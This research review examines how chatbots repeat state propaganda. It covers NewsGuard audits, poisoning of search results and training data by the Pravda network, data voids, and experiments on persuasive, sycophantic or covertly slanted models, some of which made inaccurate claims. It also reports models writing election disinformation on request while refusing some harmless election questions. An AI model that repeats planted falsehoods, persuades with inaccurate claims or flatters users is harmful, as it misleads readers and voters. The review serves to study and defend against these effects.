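Of every 100 prompts in August 2024, the chatbots answered 69 and repeated the false claim in 18, so 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered the 31 they refused equally badly, the share of prompts with a false answer would have risen from 18% to 26%. On that assumption, about 8 points of the 17-point increase came from the end of refusals and 9 from worse answers.

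The assumption may well be wrong, because chatbots may have refused the harder questions. Let q be the share of refused questions that they would have got wrong. Without refusals, the rate for August 2024 would have been

$$18 + 31q \text{ percent}$$

This ranges from 18% if the chatbots would have got all of the refused questions right to 49% if they would have got them all wrong. It reaches 35% when q is 0.55. So if they would have got slightly more than half of the refused questions wrong, their answers didn't get worse.

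If refusals count as failures, the chatbots' failure rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release. Debunks rose from 51% of responses to 65%, but the chatbots also repeated false claims more often. A refusal neither passes a false claim into the loop nor corrects it. Someone who mainly wants chatbots not to spread falsehoods will prefer to measure how often they repeat false claims, while someone who wants them to correct falsehoods will prefer the failure rate that includes refusals.

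### Did the rate really double?

The comparison also depends on the choice of months. August 2024 had one of the two lowest rates in the series. NewsGuard (2024) found a rate of 30% a month earlier, in its first edition, and NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported 40%. The table lists these rates with those from NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) and the editions for September, October and November 2024 and March, April, June, July and August 2025. The last column leaves out refusals.

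| Month | False claim | Refusal | Debunk | False, as share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 33% |
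| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The last column shows no clear trend. It averages 33%, close to the August 2025 figure. Comparing the two Julys instead of the two Augusts would have shown the false-claim rate falling by a third, from 30% to 20%.

The claims change every month, and some are harder than others. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that the rate fell that July because less breaking news gave fact-checkers time to catch up. The set of chatbots also changed slightly. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was in the audits from March to July 2025 but not in the August audits.

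The rate was a little over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). NewsGuard's announcement of its May 2026 edition gave no overall rate. That same month, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) still quoted the rise from 18% to 35%, without mentioning the refusals or the later, lower figure. The rate did rise between the two months behind those figures, but the series gives little support for the idea that chatbots were steadily getting worse.

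### How much 30 questions can show

Suppose a chatbot correctly debunks 23 of 30 false claims, or 77%, which is about the average in NPR's test. If the 30 claims are a random sample from a much larger set of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's true rate is roughly 59% to 88%. A chatbot that debunked 20 claims and one that debunked 26 could therefore be equally good.

Even this interval is too narrow if the questions come in pairs, because a chatbot that gets one question about a narrative wrong will often get the other wrong too. With n questions in pairs, and a correlation ρ between the two answers in a pair, the effective number of questions is

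$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, 30 questions provide as much information as 20 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 55–90%. If the two answers always agree, the 30 questions are equivalent to 15 independent ones, and the interval is about 51–91%.

This problem is larger in NewsGuard's monthly audits, because each audit's 300 or 330 answers all concern the same ten claims. If the answers were independent, the rise from 18% to 35% would be almost five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), too large to attribute to chance. But the monthly false-claim rates in the table have a standard deviation of 7 points, and five of the 55 possible pairs of months differ by at least 17 points, the size of that rise. Some of that variation may come from real changes in the chatbots, but the answered questions show no trend, so the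 choice of claims probably accounts for much of it.

An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore add claims before adding wordings or chatbots. To find out whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one, the auditor should give both the same claims on the same day, so that an unusually hard set of claims affects both.

NPR's comparison gave the chatbots and search engines the same questions, which makes their failure rates easier to compare. The chatbots' rate was about 8 percentage points lower. Treating every answer as independent gives an interval of roughly 1 to 16 points for the difference, so the chatbots probably do fail less often, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

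### The same claims in Mandarin and English

In July 2026 NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims in Mandarin and English. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, counting only answers to neutral and leading questions. That is about 73 false answers in Mandarin and 53 in English, out of 220 in each language.

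The figures for single chatbots are much less reliable. Meta AI had the widest gap, and Lin and Blachez describe it as 2.5 times likelier to repeat a false claim in Mandarin, based on two false answers out of 20 in English (10%) and five out of 20 in Mandarin (25%). ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot Pi did worse in English. The audit also mixes ChatGPT-5.5 with Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which their makers had replaced in 2025, so it isn't a fair comparison of companies.

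Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources that chatbots find in each language. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president. When asked in Mandarin, it repeated the claim and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. The chatbots cited the Chinese sites of the Russian state outlet Sputnik nine times in Mandarin, but never cited Sputnik in English. These citations make retrieval a likely cause. But NewsGuard didn't hold the sources fixed while changing the language, so what the models learnt in training may also contribute, as Waight and colleagues' work suggests.

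The subject made more difference than the language. The chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan 35% of the time and claims aimed at the West 20% of the time. The language gap was smaller for Taiwan (38% in Mandarin against 33% in English) than for the West (25% against 15%). This fits another of Lin and Blachez's suggestions, that the international press rarely covers local Taiwanese news. Such stories are a data void, a topic with so little reliable text that unreliable text dominates search results. If the void exists in English too, asking in English doesn't help much.

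An earlier audit, NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025), found failure rates above 50% in both Russian and Chinese. Those rates count refusals as failures, so they aren't evidence that Mandarin answers have improved since.

The same caution applies to Chinese chatbots. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven of them failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. Most of the difference came from refusals on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, so 53% overstates how often the Chinese chatbots gave false answers. To fix the refusals, a developer would have to allow the model to answer rather than give it better sources.

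### Does slant lead to false claims?

A model that favours a government may also be more likely to accept false claims that flatter that government. If so, an auditor could measure a model's slant and use it to predict which future false claims the model will accept. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tested this link more directly than the other audits here.

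They first asked four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, to rate six world leaders on a scale from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The models showed only weak favouritism towards their home countries. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, especially in simplified Chinese, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still. The model from Mistral, a French company, didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did. xAI's Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very highly, although its owner, Elon Musk, is hostile to him.

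Then they told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard a leader, on a scale from 1 to 5, and asked how strongly the models agreed with false statements about him. They collected 500 responses for each setting. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears.

The effect was less predictable for hostile falsehoods. A lower opinion of a leader generally made DeepSeek more likely to accept attacks on him, but made almost no difference for Macron and Xi. GPT-4o's agreement changed much less for hostile claims than for flattering ones. Chang and colleagues suspect that guardrails, the rules that developers add to limit what a model may say, block insults more than praise. If this is right, propaganda that glorifies a leader will get past guardrails more easily than propaganda that attacks his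 opponents.

The big weakness is that the researchers assigned the favourable opinions themselves. A model told to admire Putin may agree that he rides bears because it is playing an admirer, which doesn't show that a model with a slight slant of its own would do the same. Each leader also had only one flattering and one hostile statement, and some of the flattering ones are partly opinions, such as that Joe Biden is the most competent president at international relations. A better test would measure the slant models show without instructions, in several languages, and check whether it predicts how many false claims they accept.

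NewsGuard's July 2026 audit has some of the data for this. Besides false claims, Lin and Blachez counted stock phrases of Chinese propaganda, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", which appeared in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. Slanted language and false claims were therefore both more common in Mandarin, but they could have appeared in entirely different answers. Comparing them answer by answer within each language would show whether they go together. It wouldn't show that one causes the other, because both can come from the same state media page.

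Auditors can sometimes also spot a restriction that isn't apparent from a model's answer by reading its reasoning. DeepSeek produces intermediate text before its final answer. When Chang and colleagues asked it to rate Xi, this text mentioned a "highly sensitive topic" and the need to avoid commentary on domestic policies. The final answer included a declaration of support for Xi's leadership.

### Ordinary questions about the news

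Most people don't ask chatbots about planted falsehoods. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, factual inaccuracies 20% and missing context 14%.

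DW, one of the broadcasters, described this as chatbots misrepresenting the news 45% of the time. That makes the result sound more like a false-claim rate than it is, because the most common problem was sourcing. The 20% for inaccuracy is closer to a false-claim rate, but it isn't comparable with the 7% or 25% from NPR's test either. The broadcasters looked for any significant error in an answer, while a false-claim audit checks for one particular falsehood, so a chatbot that rejected every Russian story could still be marked inaccurate for getting an election date wrong.

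Chatbots' answers to ordinary questions can also contain slant that a false-claim audit would miss. In September 2026, NewsGuard examined seven chatbots' 168 answers to election questions. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that presents itself as a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

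## Recognising campaigns that use language models or target them

The owners of a website that poses as a local newspaper can have a language model write its articles, which makes disinformation cheaper to produce. They can also publish articles for chatbots to repeat, which gives disinformation a new route to readers. One campaign may do both. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods.

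Evidence that a campaign uses language models does little to show whether it also targets them, and the reverse is also true. Fluent false text written by a model may never reach a chatbot, and chatbots also repeat falsehoods that people wrote.

### How persuasive generated propaganda is

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from it, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new articles on the same topic. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults read some of these articles and said whether they agreed with the main point, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for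 the wall on the Mexican border.

Of the people who read no article, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended point. When the researchers excluded them, agreement rose to 45.6%, no longer clearly below the rate for the original. With better-edited instructions and only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That last figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was, because the researchers chose the best articles using the same survey answers they then reported, so some articles scored well partly by luck.

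People answered right after reading, so the 19-point gain from GPT-3's articles may not have lasted. The comparison with human propagandists is more informative, because if GPT-3 could nearly match them in 2021, the quality of a model's writing is unlikely to limit a campaign now.

Propagandists also need a model that will comply with their requests. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 2,200 requests for British election disinformation, such as news of a false voting date or posts accusing a member of parliament of misusing campaign funds. Only three models openly refused more than a tenth of the requests in any part of the test. Models that refused malicious requests generally also refused some harmless election questions, and the three were more likely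 to refuse requests to write in a right-wing voice than in a left-wing one.

In a second test, 2,340 people in Britain tried to tell the models' texts from human ones. Texts from nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time, with Llama 3 the highest at 62%. The models' texts about local voting in London passed least often. All 13 models date from 2019 to 2024, so the refusal rates don't apply to current models. Many of the requests also looked harmless on their own, such as one for a short profile of a left-wing resident of a town, and a model would need information about the whole campaign to have a reason to refuse.

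### Repetition in different words

People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable, since true statements tend to appear in many places. Repetition can also make a claim seem more widely believed. But if readers notice that several accounts have posted the same words, they may suspect a campaign and resist it.

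A language model can reword a campaign's message so that each post looks independent. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, call this "AIPasta", after "CopyPasta", the older practice of pasting one text many times. They had ChatGPT reword copied posts from two real campaigns, #StopTheSteal about the 2020 American election and #Plandemic about Covid-19. In 2024 they showed each of 1,200 Americans either copied, reworded or control posts. In the copied and reworded groups, seven of every ten posts carried the repeated message.

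The table shows the differences between groups, with 95% confidence intervals. Each outcome has its own scale. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

| Outcome | Copied vs control | Reworded vs control | Reworded vs copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | 0.11 (−0.02 to 0.24) |
| How many others seem to believe the campaign's broad claim | 1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | 1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | 0.53 (−0.96 to 2.02) |
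| Willingness to share | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

Belief did not clearly change, either in the exact claim or in two broader versions of it. Reworded posts made the campaign's claim seem more widely held, and copied posts made people less willing to share. The last column compares the two directly and shows no clear difference, so these results don't establish that rewording works better than copying. Reworded posts raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and it only just reached significance (p = 0.046).

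The experiment may understate the effect of repetition because participants saw the posts in a single session and mostly disbelieved the claims already. The illusory truth effect is strongest when people don't know whether a statement is true.

Rewording defeated the software meant to recognise AI text. Averaged over copied and reworded posts, the five detectors in the main test were right 51% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One caught only 5% of the reworded posts. Reworded copies may well also survive when developers remove duplicates from training text, though Dash and colleagues didn't test this. Because wording is a poor clue to a campaign, Goldstein and colleagues suggest looking for the fake accounts and websites that deliver the text, which reveal a campaign whether a person or a language model wrote the text.

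### What campaigns have done with models

Plenty of evidence from outside the laboratory shows that propagandists use language models, but much less shows what they gain. Williams and colleagues cite a count in which the number of AI-written articles grew by 474% on disinformation sites and 57% on mainstream news sites between January 2022 and May 2023. NewsGuard had counted more than 3,000 AI-generated news sites by March 2026, according to Sadeghi, who led its research on chatbots and foreign influence. These figures measure output, so they don't show how many people read the articles.

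The security company Recorded Future (2025) describes CopyCop, a network of fake news sites, and attributes part of its activity to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, reportedly helped pay for language models that the network runs on its own machines. No AI company can refuse the network's requests to these models or close its account. By contrast, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, another Russian operation, for using ChatGPT to write campaign material. AI companies' own reports on misuse will therefore tend to miss the best-equipped operators.

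Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which are programs that people set up to post and comment automatically. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used a language model to label 673,127 posts and checked a sample of the labels against the judgments of two experts. About 1% of the posts were political propaganda, and these made up 42% of all political posts. Only 1.5% of agents posted any propaganda, and ten agents wrote 24% of it.

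Other agents mostly didn't reply with propaganda of their own. Of the comments on political propaganda posts, 6.6% were also political propaganda, and 69% were neither political nor propaganda. The propaganda label is based on persuasive technique, whether or not the post is false. People prompt these agents, so the posts partly reflect what their owners asked for.

Chatbots can also repeat text that models wrote. The false claims that chatbots repeated in NewsGuard's 570-prompt audit of 2024 came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation whose fake local papers included the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, writes that AI partly powered those sites. The stories passed from text to chatbot answer once, and the audit doesn't show whether this amplified them.

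### The Pravda network

LLM grooming means publishing large amounts of text for language models to pick up, more than for people to read. The main suspect is the Pravda network. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual model, the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 as a system of more than 190 websites. The sites do no reporting of their own. They republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, which credits the American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, with the figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024. The group warned that this text was probably flooding the training data of language models.

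Almost nobody reads the sites. Re: Russia estimates their audience at about 1,000 unique visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels average 43 subscribers. Even if each of 150 sites had 1,000 visitors, the network would publish about two articles for every visitor. This mismatch between output and audience is the best sign that the intended readers are machines, and an analyst can spot it without assessing the text.

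Pravda's 3.6 million articles don't prove that the network was built to influence language models, because propagandists also inflate their activity to justify their budgets. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quote Dougan telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But his known work is for CopyCop, so the remark is weak evidence of what the people who run Pravda intend.

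Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard on false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. NewsGuard's ordinary audits around that time found that chatbots repeated other false stories about as often, so the 33.5% is not evidence that the network's flood of articles made any difference. To show an effect, NewsGuard would have had to compare how often chatbots repeated similar claims that the network had and hadn't spread.

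DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council in Washington, has more direct evidence. Its *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles, X's Community Notes and chatbot answers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the Common Crawl archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

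A monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so even if one held all 40,000 Pravda pages, they would make up only 2 in every 100,000. That is far below the share of state-coordinated material that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese-language text. DFRLab thinks the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers on Russian foreign policy. That seems too confident for widely covered subjects, but a few hundred pages could be most of what has been written on an obscure question.

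DFRLab also tested whether propaganda had made its way into a trained model, Llama 3.1, by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it continued word for word. The model almost exactly continued a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model failed to continue articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Common Crawl's copies of pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, were mostly empty because the sites load their text with a script that its crawler doesn't run.

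The number of pages is evidently a poor predictor of what a model learns. A model can learn a claim without memorising its wording, so a failed test doesn't prove that it learnt nothing. The training data for this version of Llama ended in December 2023, before most of Pravda's output, so DFRLab couldn't test the network's own effect.

### Flooding or missing information?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that chatbots cite Pravda mostly because of data voids rather than grooming. In April 2025 they gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin claims, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were linked in 34 answers (8%), four of which used the link to support the claim.

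All 34 came from prompts about narrow claims, such as details of a supposed laboratory, and none from the three prompts about well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked. The researchers reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared for every kind of prompt.

The study used only 13 prompts, and it doesn't explain most of the false answers it found. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, accounting for 14 of the 21 false answers, yet nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learnt them in training or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely because several chatbots gave the same false answers, but they didn't test this.

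They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones, though obscure prompts are the right way to test what happens in a data void.

A campaign can create a void by inventing a story, because no reliable page will have refuted the story before it appears. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on Ukraine. Sadeghi describes several chatbots repeating this, although Denmark's military said that no such instructor existed. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies everything, including stories that Western media cover thoroughly.

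Researchers could distinguish between the explanations with an experiment that varies the amounts of false and reliable text independently. They could invent harmless stories, put them in a closed search index, and count how often a chatbot repeats them. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Pages in the index | Volume alone matters | Missing information alone matters | Volume matters only in a void |
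|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false, none reliable | Few errors | Many errors | Few errors |
| 100 false, none reliable | Many | Many | Many |
| 1 false, 3 reliable | Few | Few | Few |
| 100 false, 3 reliable | Many | Few | Few |

Doing the same with training text would test the slower route. Neither test could show what a publisher intended. Establishing that would require documents or witnesses.

The audits so far come closest to this when someone removes the suspect sites. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other propaganda sites for them. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites turned up in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed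 with the contested claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed with only 34 answers. Still, both results suggest that chatbots can find Pravda's stories elsewhere.

Data voids don't explain all citations of sources that hostile states own or influence either. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited such sources in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of these citations, and most were to open Russian state media and institutions. The citations were most frequent on well-documented topics, where there was no void. If a campaign had been behind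 them, one would expect them to increase before the vote, but they did not increase.

The answers in Latvia were generally factual, though they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. So a shortage of reliable text may explain many false answers, while ordinary search habits explain why chatbots cite state media. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to RT and Sputnik even though the EU blocked both in 2022, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

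Some campaigns may rely on looking credible instead of on volume, so counting articles would not reveal them. InternetUA reports that the British think tank Demos studied 3,000 chatbot answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% debunked them. Demos calls it "RAG poisoning" to place false material on sites that look trustworthy so that a chatbot searching for information takes them for reliable sources.

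### Was writing ever the bottleneck?

Sceptics argue that propagandists never lacked false stories, since the web already had more than anyone could read. Propagandists need an audience willing to believe their stories, and using a language model to write more of them doesn't supply one. Pravda's 1,000 visitors and the indifferent comments on Moltbook fit this view. Even Sadeghi, who thinks the danger is serious, notes that several analyses of the 2024 elections found that fears of AI-made falsehoods were largely overblown and that most falsehoods still came from crude video edits, memes and doctored headlines.

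Exaggerating the threat can also do harm. Alyukov and colleagues cite research suggesting that alarm about disinformation can lower trust in accurate news and increase support for repressive policies. A Russian campaign called Operation Overload flooded fact-checkers with debunking requests, which diverted their time and attention.

One reply to the sceptics is that writing did cost money. Williams and colleagues note that Russia's Internet Research Agency, at its height in 2016, employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week. That is only two or three items per person a week, so much of the staff's time must have gone on other work, such as running fake accounts, which partly supports the sceptics. Goldstein and colleagues answer that money saved on writing can be spent on that other work.

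The stronger reply is that a page no human visits can still reach people if a chatbot finds it and repeats its claim. State media can then quote the chatbot as an independent authority, which Sadeghi says Russian and Chinese outlets have already done. A few pages on the right topic, where little else has been published, may be more effective than millions elsewhere, so the sceptics can be right about volume and still underestimate the risk.

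Alyukov and colleagues object that chatbots repeat disinformation only when a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. GDI tested chatbots on questions of this kind, and their safeguards often failed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers, though they often named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken a village called Volnoye, Mistral gave answers ranging from no evidence to an unqualified yes.

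AI companies could estimate from their own records how often people ask such questions, and Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish aggregate figures.

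## Measuring what slanted answers do to readers

The effect of a model's answers on readers' beliefs is easier to test than the other steps in the loop, because researchers can randomly assign people to models. The results depend heavily on what the model does. Many people change their views after talking to a model that argues for one side. Merely agreeing with users can make them more certain of an opinion, though in one large experiment it made their choices less extreme.

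### How such an experiment works

People who choose a left-leaning chatbot probably leaned left already, so comparing its users with everyone else would reveal little about the chatbot's effect. Experimenters therefore randomly assign people to talk to a slanted model, talk to a neutral model or have a conversation about something else, and ask them the same questions before and after. Suppose support for a policy rises from 50 to 58 points among people who talked to a slanted model, and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The effect is 6 points, because support would have risen 2 points anyway.

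A control conversation shows how much of a change comes from chatting itself. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), some people discussed gun control with a chatbot that agreed with them, some with one that challenged them and some with one that had no special instructions. A fourth group, the control, talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026).

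The effect a study measures depends on its comparison group. Comparing a political chat with a slanted model to a chat about pets gives the total effect of talking politics with that model. Comparing it to a political chat with a neutral model gives the effect of the slant alone, but only if that model really is neutral.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 British adults. Each person answered three questions about a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their rating in writing. A model then argued for the statement over two to ten turns, and the person answered the same questions again. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after being assigned to a group. If annoyed people leave, the results will overstate how persuasive the model is. But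 the results hardly changed when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had been persuaded.

### Many claims, some of them false

The experiments used 19 models and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. The researchers told the models to persuade, so the results measure what models can do when used to change minds, rather than the unintended influence of an ordinary chatbot. In an average set-up, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. A 200-word text by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more.

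Each model followed one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective set told the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence, and it moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that work for human campaigners, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction.

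Giving the model personal information about its reader added only 0.4 points, although many people fear that chatbots will tailor propaganda to each reader. Making a model bigger added an estimated 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it. But two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers took to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, so the developer's post-training can matter more than size.

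The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion best. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between their set-ups. However, they randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A model instructed to use evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the subject, which could explain some of the effect.

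To check accuracy, a version of GPT-4o with web search scored 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and gave 19% of them 50 or less. Its scores correlated well (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers, but this comparison covered only 198 messages, all from an older GPT-4o that made fewer claims than the most persuasive models. The researchers had also picked messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with typical messages.

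Accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. The table gives four comparisons in percentage points. The two changes in brackets were too small to distinguish from chance.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models send whichever candidate reply a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
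| Llama models train on earlier persuasive conversations | (+0.3) | +4.9 |
| A Llama model has instructions to make up information, instead of instructions to use facts | (−0.7) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims were a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. Telling the model to invent information raised false claims by 2.5 points without making it more persuasive, although such a small rise is a weak test. Across all the set-ups, false claims also had no persuasive advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model producing many claims quickly may make more false ones because it runs out of good ones.

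A developer could therefore unintentionally increase misinformation just by rewarding a model for changing minds. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at first. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, or nearly seven per conversation. The average set-up produced 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one.

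The accurate claims can still amount to paltering, since the model chose them all to support one side.

### Slant that people don't notice

A chatbot can also sway people who are only looking for information. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. Each person talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The liberal and conservative versions had hidden instructions to be slanted, which the researchers didn't mention until the end.

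In the first task, each person learnt about two obscure political topics by discussing them with a model. One topic was usually supported by conservatives and the other by liberals. The conservative topics were covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end) and international unilateralism. The liberal topics were multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. About four in five people opened by asking what the topic was, much as they would with a search engine, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

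The table shows how likely people were to move in a conservative direction, compared with members of the same party who had talked to the neutral model. The figures are odds ratios calculated from the published coefficients. A value of 1 means no difference, above 1 means a shift to the right, and below 1 means a shift to the left. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Who, and which topic | Liberal model | Conservative model |
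|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative topic | 0.43* | 2.7* |
| Republicans, conservative topic | 0.45* | 1.2 |
| Democrats, liberal topic | 1.0 | 4.2* |
| Republicans, liberal topic | 1.2 | 4.1* |

Members of both parties shifted towards the other side's views after using a model with that bias. The conservative model didn't clearly move Republicans on conservative topics, perhaps because they already agreed. The liberal model seems to have had no effect on liberal topics, but the neutral model it was compared with moved both parties to the left on those topics. That left little room for the liberal model to show a further effect, and it makes the conservative model's effect look larger than it would against a control group that hadn't moved.

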